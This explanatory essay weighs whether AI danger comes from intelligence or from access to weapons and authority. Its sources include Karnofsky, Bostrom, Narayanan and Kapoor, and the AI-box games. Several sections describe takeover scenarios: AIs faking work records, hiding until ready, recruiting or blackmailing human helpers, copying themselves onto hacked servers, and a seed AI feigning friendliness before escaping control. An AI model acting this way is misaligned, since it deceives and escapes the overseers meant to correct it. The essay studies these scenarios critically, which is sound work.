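# Whether an AI with a weapon is more dangerous than an AI with intelligence alone, and what access to nuclear weapons changes

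## What do intelligence alone, a weapon and authority mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm through its own reasoning and through the systems people connect it to, and researchers disagree about which matters more. Some expect the danger to grow with intelligence, because a sufficiently intelligent system could obtain whatever machines, money or helpers it lacks. Others expect the danger to depend on the tools and permissions people give it, so they worry more about a simple program with a gun than about a highly intelligent one that only answers questions. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case for both groups, because no other machine lets a single decision cause so much destruction so quickly.

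Part of the disagreement arises because "intelligence" and "power" each have several meanings. Two people can agree on every fact and still argue because they use the words differently.

### Capability, access, authority and power

Capability is what a system can work out or do when it has suitable tools. Access is the tools, networks, machines and people that the system can act through. Authority is permission for its decisions to take effect without someone else's approval. Power is the ability to change the world, and it combines the other three.

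In a hospital, for example, a medical student who has memorised the pharmacology textbook has capability, because she knows which drug a patient needs and how much. The cleaner who carries the key to the drug cupboard at night has access. The consultant at home has authority, because a nurse will give an injection if he orders it by telephone. The anaesthetist in the operating theatre has power, because she knows the drugs, has them within reach and needs nobody's approval to use them.

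There are also two ways to restrain the cleaner. A rule against opening the cupboard limits his authority but leaves him with the key. Taking the key away limits his access, but only if he can't pick the lock. Much of the argument about AI is over whether a very capable system could gain access that people had tried to deny it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, similarly divide intelligence into capability and power in a 2025 essay, which the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog. They do so because they think talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" has confused the subject. (A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) For weapons, it helps to divide power further into access and authority, because an AI can be connected to a weapon without having permission to use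 it, or have permission without being connected.

A machine can have more or less authority to act. A bank transfer that waits for the customer's confirmation has a human in the loop, meaning that it cannot proceed until a person approves it. A direct debit has a human on the loop, because the money leaves the account unless the customer stops it. The first arrangement formally gives the machine less authority, but a customer who taps "confirm" without reading gives most of their own authority away.

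### How alone is "intelligence alone"?

Strictly, intelligence alone would mean a computer with no output. It could solve any problem without changing anything outside itself. The film *WarGames* began with a similar idea about a person. Its co-writer Lawrence Lasker imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking, almost completely paralysed by motor neurone disease, finding the unified theory of physics and being unable to tell anyone. A machine in that position would be safe but useless, so nobody has a reason to build one.

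If one person can read the machine's text, the machine can act through that person. The reader's judgement is a real barrier, but the reader has hands, a telephone and a job, and the system can do whatever the reader is able and willing to do for it. Hawking communicated for decades through a computer voice, a channel about this narrow, and it was enough to influence a whole science.

With internet access, an AI system is no longer limited to a single reader. It can write to strangers, try passwords, look for flaws in other people's software and switch from one line of attack to another. Most of this requires an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. An agent that also has money and accounts can rent computers, order goods and pay people to do physical tasks that it can't do without a body, such as giving someone fifty dollars to collect a parcel.

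The phrase "intelligence alone" covers at least four situations, and the last two already include a lot of access. People who warn about intelligence alone usually have internet access in mind, while people who dismiss the warning often picture a program on an isolated computer. The common reply that someone could switch the computer off is sound for an isolated computer, but weaker if the program could have copied itself elsewhere.

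### Three cases

Three cases, simplified on purpose, keep these things apart.

1. **A very capable AI with only a network connection.** It can send and receive data. It has no robot and no weapon, and nobody has given it permission to decide anything. Its capability is high, its access is wide but made up entirely of messages and code, and its authority is nil.
2. **A limited AI that aims and fires a weapon.** Think of a gun turret or a small drone with software that recognises vehicles. It could not write a letter, let alone plan a campaign. If it selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, it is an autonomous weapon, and its authority covers every shot. If a soldier must confirm each target, the access stays the same and the authority shrinks.
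3. **An AI whose output can shape or start a nuclear launch.** The setting is nuclear command and control: the people, sensors, procedures and communications through which a state orders, launches or holds back its nuclear weapons.

The third case ranges from programs that shape a launch decision to programs that start a launch. A program that sends a launch order by itself has full authority. A program that sorts satellite data and alerts an officer to incoming missiles has none, because the officer and his superiors still decide. But they must decide within minutes, based on the program's output, and may have no other source to check it against. A chart of who may order what would not show this influence. The program's capability can be anything from simple pattern-matching to superintelligence.

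Real systems will not stay in one category. A networked AI that broke into the control software of a drone fleet would have moved from intelligence alone to having a weapon without anyone's permission. Much of the disagreement is about how easily that could happen.

### What sets the harm off

Harm needs a cause as well as a means. A loaded gun in a drawer hurts nobody, and neither does a superintelligence that follows its owners' decent requests. The cause may be misalignment, which means that the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It may be a malicious user who uses the system to harm someone. Or it may be an error without any bad aim, such as a faulty sensor, a mislabelled image or a situation the designers never thought of.

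Narayanan and Kapoor's list, as Wladawsky-Berger quotes it, consists of accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. Accidents, misuse and misalignment match the causes just given. Arms races come one stage earlier, because fear of a rival gives a government a reason to hand authority to a machine before the government has grounds to trust it.

Each cause matters more in some of the three cases than in others. An AI with only a network connection can do damage by mistake, for instance by wiping a company's files. To kill people on a large scale, it would have to find helpers, money and materials and put them together in the right order. It would not do all that by mistake; either the system or its user would have to keep pursuing that aim. With the armed AI, engineers and soldiers have already put the weapon together, so the software can kill people just by mistaking a tractor for a tank.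 With the nuclear AI, a single false alarm could lead to killing on a large scale if officers believe it.

Suppose an unarmed AI's plan to cause harm has ten steps, and each works nine times out of ten. The whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent, and only if something chooses each step with the same end in view. Now suppose that an armed system makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though nobody intended harm. These numbers are illustrative, and both calculations treat each step or decision as independent of the others. That assumption suits the armed system better than the plan, because a capable AI that sees a step fail can try another route, which raises its chance of success. The more capable the AI is, the less protection the number of steps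 provides.

### The two views

Those who consider intelligence the main danger see the weapon as the last and least important step. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post, makes this argument in reply to critics who point out that computers have no arms or legs. (Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz while the technicians' screens showed false readings; Skynet is the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films.) The post argues that an AI could defeat humanity without exotic technology, using drones, cyberweapons, engineered viruses and robots, if it were a good enough strategist to get hold of them and use them together. It compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, in which a few large advantages and otherwise ordinary sieges brought down an empire. The AI it imagines starts as an adviser to the company that hosts it, secretly spreads into rival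 firms, and waits while people build it an economy of robots because robots are profitable. Keeping today's AI away from weapons would not help much against such a system, since it would acquire them later, probably with human help.

Those who put access first focus on the steps between an AI's capability and its effect on the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view that there are many such steps and that risks become real when somebody deploys a system, so people have many chances to intervene. They compare AI to electricity and expect their argument to hold even if capabilities keep rising fast, because many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can keep control of an AI whose aims are not quite right without any scientific breakthrough.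 Kapoor and Narayanan treat misuse separately in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They grant that an attacker can use a new tool without waiting for organisations to adopt it, which is slow, and argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society has prepared.

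A reader commenting on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* objects that the story supports the case for regulating uses of AI instead of intelligence as such. Its AI kills through robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, and could not do so if people kept control of them. The commenter allows that an AI might be persuasive enough to make such control impossible, but notes that a very capable program would not necessarily be that persuasive. The objection is logically fair, but it has less force against the story itself, in which people willingly hand over the factories for good commercial reasons.

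Both camps accept that harm has to pass through physical things, but they disagree about how easily a capable AI can gain access to them. If access is easy, an AI that starts with intelligence alone can get a weapon or authority without being given either. If access is hard, people determine how dangerous AI becomes by choosing what to connect it to. Neither text settles the matter. The forum post assumes a vastly superhuman adversary, which already implies most of its conclusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis looks almost tautological to anyone who shares their view of how technology and society interact.

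### Where the question came from

Novelists and film-makers were the first to consider an AI with nuclear weapons. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970, the United States gives a supercomputer inside the Rocky Mountains full control of its nuclear weapons. In the film, the machine discovers a Soviet counterpart and asks for a link. When the two governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other side's territory. The designer, Charles Forbin, concludes that control of the missiles is the machine's only real power, and engineers secretly start replacing the triggers with fakes. This attempt to take away the machine's access to weapons fails because of its intelligence. Colossus has been watching all along, and it detonates two warheads as punishment.

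In *WarGames* (1983), a computer nearly starts a nuclear war through error rather than hostility. Engineers install the computer, called WOPR, to replace missile officers after many of them refuse to turn their launch keys in a drill. A teenager looking for games dials into it and starts one named "Global Thermonuclear War". The program cannot tell a simulation from the real thing, and it tries to win. It first feeds false attack data to officers at the North American air defence headquarters, who come close to retaliating. When they hold back, it begins guessing the launch codes. The film thus shows two ways a machine could cause a nuclear launch, by influencing the people who decide and by launching the missiles itself. The premise is more plausible than it sounds. Willis Ware, a computer-security expert at the RAND Corporation, assured the writers that even a secure military computer might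 have an outside line so that staff could work from home at weekends.

A year later *The Terminator* established the popular image of a dangerous AI as a defence network that becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. In all three stories people give the machine its weapons before the trouble begins, so none of them shows how a machine might acquire weapons itself.

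That question came to the fore in May 2014, when Hawking wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article was prompted by another film, in which a scientist's mind lives on inside a computer. Their near-term worry was autonomous weapons, and they mentioned calls for a treaty to ban them. For the longer term, they imagined a machine that outsmarts financial markets, invents faster than human researchers, manipulates political leaders and develops weapons that people cannot understand. Nobody gives this machine weapons; it uses its intelligence to get them, along with money and allies. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short run on who controls it, and in the long run on whether anyone can control it.

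Hawking repeated the warning that December in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, when asked about the new word-prediction software that helped him speak. He said full AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The same report quotes Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed people would stay in charge for "a decently long time" but said nobody could know what a machine beyond human intelligence would do. None of these claims was based on experiments. The recent landmarks Hawking and his co-authors could cite included self-driving cars and phone assistants such as Siri.

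Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the idea at book length the same year in *Superintelligence*. He listed abilities, including hacking and persuasion, that could let a system that starts as only software overpower its makers.

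## How could an AI with no body and no weapon cause physical harm?

Bostrom and the writers who agree with him rely on three premises:

1. People who act only from a distance, through messages or code, already cause physical harm.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could do whatever such a person can do, and could do it faster and in many copies at once.
3. Other people and existing machines would do the physical work.

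If all three premises are true, an AI with only a network connection could injure or kill people. Whether any AI would try is a separate question, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets aside in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether the systems would win. The premises also don't specify how much harm an AI could do. They are easy to accept if the harm is one factory fire, and much harder to accept if it is the defeat of every army on Earth, which is what Karnofsky has in mind.

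### Harm from a distance

People can do physical harm without being present. The programmers behind Stuxnet sabotaged a nuclear plant with code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the simpler example of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The example appears in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

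The comparison with a jailed gang boss somewhat overstates the AI's power. The boss has usually built his gang before his arrest, and its members know him, owe him favours and fear him. An AI that starts with only a network connection has to find strangers and give them a reason to help. The comparison is also weaker for large-scale harm, because a boss in a cell can order a murder much more easily than a war.

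To address scale, Karnofsky imagines a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as Earth's and growing fast, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a large population of AIs in the same position. Most readers would probably worry about the imagined attackers, but the scenario assumes they already have skill and numbers, and a real AI would have to acquire both.

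### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom discusses the skill in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, where he describes six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 post that introduced the chapter to an online reading group, lists them with their uses:

- **Intelligence amplification:** making itself more intelligent.
- **Strategising:** reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- **Social manipulation:** winning support and escaping human control.
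- **Hacking:** stealing hardware, money and infrastructure.
- **Technology research:** creating military force and means of surveillance.
- **Economic productivity:** earning money to pay for a takeover.

An AI doesn't need a body to use any of these skills, and it could use one skill to acquire another. For example, a system that was very good at AI research might give itself the social skills it lacked.

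Bostrom calls an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could out-plan all of humanity together would by definition win almost any contest of planning, so the important question is whether such an AI could come about. In Bostrom's account, it could do so through self-improvement. Researchers build a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself and gradually does more of that work than they do, until its intelligence rises very quickly. It then forms a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if it needs to. It acts openly only in the final stage, which it might begin by killing people to remove opposition.

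In a review quoted in the reading-group post, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence would bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small improvement in the brain let humans dominate other animals. Davis replies that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without any such effect. On this view, a superintelligence might be far cleverer than humans without controlling them, just as elephants are far cleverer than mice but don't control them.

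One member of the reading group suggested a reason for the difference. People 20,000 years ago had roughly our brains but very little of our power, which grew as each generation added to what the last had learned. On this view, intelligence matters mostly because it lets a species accumulate knowledge. This supports Davis's objection to the claim that raw intelligence is enough. It is less reassuring about AI, because developers train language models on much of what people have written, so such a system wouldn't need 20,000 years to catch up.

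### How many copies could there be?

Karnofsky thinks AI systems only about as capable as people could defeat humanity by outnumbering us. His calculation uses "biological anchors", the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when companies would have enough computing power to train an AI that could transform the world. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer.

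He assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, as one system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the developer then spends as much computing power on running the system as it spent on training it:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 320 million years

That is enough for about 320 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky estimates that "several hundred million" copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on each computer. He chose inputs that fit a fairly early arrival of such AI, and says Cotra's central estimates would give a larger number.

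As of 2026, the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Karnofsky's run is 2,000 times larger. Epoch also finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take just under five years.

Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run an AI, on the other hand, looks high for today's models. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token (a word or piece of a word), and that a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 could therefore produce that many tokens with between 1/120 and 1/20 of the computation Karnofsky allows for eight hours.

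But GPT-5 may get less done per token than a person does, so Epoch also uses software tasks timed by the research organisation METR. On these, GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. The table repeats Karnofsky's division with these figures.

| Computing power spent | Cost of running one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | about 320 million |
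| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | about 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | GPT-5, at human thinking speed | 10 to 57 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | GPT-5, on METR's tasks | 0.3 to 17 million |

The copies in the upper two rows work around the clock, while those in the lower two each do one human workday's worth of work per day. The lower two rows also combine one company's training run with another's running costs, so only their rough size is meaningful. Epoch's own estimate, based on the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, is about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

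Epoch counts these workers only on tasks that AI can already do, whereas Karnofsky imagines copies that can do everything a remote worker can. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that its author, who works remotely, tried to get current language models to do the job and found that they can't. Models have been improving quickly, and Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that they can handle software tasks that take people hours and are about to handle ones that take a full day. Still, ten million copies that can each do only part of a job are not equivalent to ten million remote workers.

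Alexander's article also compares Cotra's forecast with later measurements. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200 per cent. When another analyst put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved to 2030. *Contra Alexander’s Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

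That quantity is Karnofsky's 10³⁰. If 10²⁸ FLOP is enough, human-level AI will arrive sooner but in smaller numbers, about 3 million copies if each needs as much computing power to run as he assumes. The numbers could then grow quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, seven million AI workers would become about 450 million after three years, if the computing power needed to run each one stayed the same. Hundreds of millions is therefore plausible, though more so a few years after human-level AI arrives than on its first day.

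AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. This prediction assumes large gains in efficiency.

Having many copies helps an attacking AI only if the copies act together. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will own AI systems, which will keep one another in check. He answers that they won't if the AIs share aims that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate. That is true, but it assumes the coordination. Systems that rival companies train for different customers may have no common aim. Copies of a single model are more likely to agree, but they also share weaknesses, so a test that exposes one copy could expose them all.

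### Who would supply the hands?

The simplest way to get something done in the physical world is to ask a person to do it. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit people through manipulation, deception, blackmail or honest promises, such as better treatment once AIs are in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares add payment, and give two examples of language models bringing people together. In one, the models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. In the other, they write, a model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, without even trying. They also note that many users demanded GPT-4o's return after OpenAI switched it off, although the model had done nothing to recruit them except flatter them by reflex.

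The favours in all these cases were small, such as an evening out or an angry message, and nobody had a strong reason to refuse. Controlled trials of AI persuasion provide better evidence than these anecdotes.

An AI's one advantage over a human recruiter is that it can approach a huge number of people. If one person in 100,000 would knowingly help with something dangerous, an AI that wrote to 10 million people would find 100 helpers. But if one recipient in 1,000 reported the message, the police would receive 10,000 reports. (Both rates are invented.) A cautious AI would do better to choose its targets carefully, or to use people who don't know what they are helping with, such as a courier delivering a box or a machinist making a part from a drawing in the course of ordinary work.

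An AI that breaks into computers doesn't need to persuade anyone. Karnofsky believes that security flaws are common and that an intruder needs only moderate skill to find plenty of them. AI agents have since broken into real organisations' systems. An intruder can steal money and computing time, but to cause physical harm it has to reach a computer that controls something dangerous, such as a vehicle or a power station.

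An AI could earn money by writing software or trading shares, and spend it on servers, which customers can usually rent without showing up in person. A member of the *Superintelligence* reading group worried that a trading program could come to own a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets first, and make people buy shares in person and on paper. These measures would work against an AI that tried to own everything, but not against one that made a few thousand dollars a week and paid its bills.

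New technology is the hardest route to judge. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, which would make engineered pathogens one possible route. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* observes that almost nobody has estimated how long a superintelligence would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need. Without such estimates, it is hard to test the claim that a superintelligence would invent a way to cause harm. Faster thinking would shorten some parts of research, but it wouldn't make cell cultures grow faster.

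Robots could eventually replace human helpers. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, and that developers are making quick progress by training the software in simulation. A clever enough AI could then take control of robots by hacking or trickery, if companies had not already put it in charge of them. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives reasons to expect slower progress. Training data for robots is scarce, and Google closed an "arm farm" where robot arms practised around the clock to generate it. Developers also struggle to simulate realistic surroundings for complicated tasks.

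Even with perfect robot software, there would be too few robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought notes that a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it is trained, whereas building millions of humanoid robots would take years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought therefore expects a period in which AI directs human workers, perhaps through the cameras and microphones in their phones. It guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, but calls the whole analysis rough.

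So for some years at least, people would do most of the physical work, many of them for wages under an employer's instructions. During that time an AI would still depend on people for repairs and electricity, and would not be what Cotra calls self-sufficient in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*.

### Could people switch it off?

Karnofsky accepts that people could cut the power to the servers, which would make things harder for hostile AIs. He expects a large population of them to prepare for this by acquiring an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run computers safely. Human allies could rent the building and servers in their own names, so the operation would look no more suspicious to the authorities than a trading firm. Or the AIs could stay on their owner's servers and fake the records to make it look like they were working hard for the company. They would mostly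 behave well until they were ready, just as people planning a revolution avoid hopeless attacks. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions can turn from quiet to violent very quickly.

He thinks running only a few human-level AIs might not be safer. There would then be plenty of computing power and little competition for it, which the researcher Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder. One AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself could recruit a few people, earn money and rent more machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the companies building the most advanced AI use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so much of the available power would lie outside them. But its owners may notice when their machines slow down or their bills go up.

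Karnofsky admits that these scenarios are speculative. He offers them to show that people shouldn't count on one particular way of stopping AI, such as switching off servers. They do show that, but they give little idea of how often an AI's plan would succeed against people looking for it.

### The AI-box role-plays

Developers could try to avoid all these routes by never connecting the AI to anything except a screen. Around 2002, people often suggested this to Yudkowsky. He answered that a mind far more intelligent than ours would persuade its keeper to let it out. When they replied that nothing could persuade them, he offered to play the AI himself and try to persuade them.

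According to Yudkowsky's website, the two players met in a private text chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the other player, the "gatekeeper", if he had not agreed to release the AI by the end. Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both agreed to release the AI. Neither player was to reveal what they had said.

The players agreed in advance only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller set of rules, and says he had followed the AI player's rules in both games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, because the gatekeeper has to decide to let the AI out. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none.

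In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that he played three more games after people began to offer stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper who let him out later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money. Yudkowsky has said only that he "did it the hard way" and used no special trick.

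Other people's results are mixed too. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* reports two wins by Tuxedage, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games, of which he won three, are too few to give a success rate, and he chose his opponents. Because the conversations are secret, nobody can check whether the winning arguments would work on a trained guard or outside a game.

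The rules also favour the AI in ways that a real laboratory would not. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply state that it has provided one, and it also decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs. The gatekeeper may not consult real friends. A reader of the frustrated player's account said he would want to think a real AI's arguments over for a night and discuss them with other clever people, which the game does not allow.

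On the other hand, Yudkowsky is not a superintelligence. He couldn't bribe anyone or smuggle out a harmful design, and a real AI might do both, so his losses are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. But Russell and McFadzean were sure that nothing could persuade them, and he persuaded them both, so a guard's confidence is poor evidence that the guard is safe.

### Does the argument assume access from the start?

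Every route described here begins with an AI that can already send messages or run code. A critic can fairly object that intelligence alone causes no harm in any of them. The AI also needs a channel to the outside world, and somebody has to provide it.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a useful AI must be able to affect something, since nobody has a reason to build a computer with no output. Owners also have a strong financial reason to give an AI more connections than the minimum. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do a debugging job for $1 to $10, while a company would pay an engineer $50 to $100 for the same job.

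The reply shows that a useful AI has some access, but the argument requires more than that. A program that suggests molecules to chemists and an agent that runs a company's accounts and pays its suppliers are both useful, but the agent starts much closer to being able to hire somebody. The important question is how much further access a system could gain from its starting point. A weak system may be unable to gain any, while one with Bostrom's superpowers could start from almost anywhere. For systems in between, the starting point matters a great deal, and customers keep giving them more access because an assistant that can send an email is more useful to them than one that can only draft it.

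## What can an AI not do without tools, people or authority?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep an AI's power small however capable it becomes, because people decide what to connect it to.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans get their power from technology rather than from better brains. People today can alter the planet's climate, and their distant ancestors would already have considered them "superintelligent". Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather ask how much power AI systems will have than how far AI could exceed human intelligence.

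Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared catastrophe into two steps. Growing capability first gives AI systems more power, and that power then leads to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the power instead. They consider good aims a weak defence, partly because a model often lacks information about how its work will be used. A request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

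Narayanan and Kapoor borrow most of their methods for controlling AI from other kinds of engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege" in computer security, each user or program gets only the access that its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system when it passes a safety limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to have to approve every action, because the person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. They also expect organisations to grant authority in stages. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible", the owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

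Limiting the power of AI systems is different from limiting who may have them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies or governments, because they say this would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

They also leave military AI out of their argument, calling it a concern that needs deeper analysis. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, where a country that neglects safety mostly harms itself, and note that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. The comparison offers little reassurance about military AI, because fear of a rival can push a government to skip tests that a cautious company would run.

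### What do their critics say?

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, responds to the complaint that "intelligence" is too vague to compare across species. It argues that the same reasoning would prove that no machine can be larger than a human, because nobody can say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, yet a jumbo jet is larger than a person. This is a fair answer about extreme cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still argue that people should control what an AI system can reach.

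Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution in important decisions partly because hospitals, courts and insurers still mostly use simple statistical models that are decades old. The AI Futures Project gives a more damaging reply, that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also mentions $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. Most of these users have given AI influence but not authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion, for example, still signs the prescription. But the figures show that employees can use AI in important decisions before their employers have agreed to it.

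The group accepts that controls on access are useful while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would hold against something much more capable, just as a good password stops an ordinary thief but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that AI will also help defenders, who can examine a suspect system's internals and monitor it with simpler, more reliable systems. This is plausible if the suspect system is slightly more capable than the people and systems monitoring it, but harder to believe if it is far more capable.

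The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who shares some of Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts, argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that power comes mainly from the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. For example, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the usual commercial ways, and thinks this is more likely than one AI outwitting the world.

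A single AI is arguably already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would then be more like the whole of industrial Britain than like one Trevithick. The copies would give an AI plenty of labour and skill, but not legitimacy. Soldiers and tax inspectors wouldn't obey it just because it had many copies. It would have to win people's trust, or work through somebody they already obey.

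### Knowledge that takes time

Some knowledge requires slow experiments, however clever the experimenter is. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a car that learns from its mistakes on a real road may kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from people or organisations, as in drug trials and economic policy, because society won't allow rapid experiments on them.

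The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It concludes that self-driving cars were slow to develop because their software learned too little from each example, and that future AI could learn more. An AI might also discover a lot about human behaviour from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT every day.

This works well for driving, but less well when the experiment measures something slow. If a researcher wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, better learning won't shorten the wait. She might find an early sign in the blood, but would then need evidence that the sign predicts heart attacks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a broader version of this objection in a reply to Bostrom at Vox. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) reports that the first of his five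 reasons not to worry was that genuine intelligence takes more than raw computing power.

The need for experiments would delay an AI that had to invent a new weapon. The delay would be much shorter for an AI that used existing weapons, because armies have already done the experiments.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Some events are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would sometimes get them wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "irreducible error", and think that trained people can already forecast political events such as elections nearly as well as is possible.

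A calculation shows what being close to the limit would mean. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event really has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected score of:

0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22

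A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent, and has an expected score of:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

No amount of intelligence can improve on 0.21, and perfection is barely better than being roughly right.

But perhaps the 70 per cent reflects the limits of what forecasters know, not only randomness in the events. Suppose a better forecaster can see that half of such events have a 95 per cent chance and the other half 45 per cent. Its expected score falls to about 0.15.

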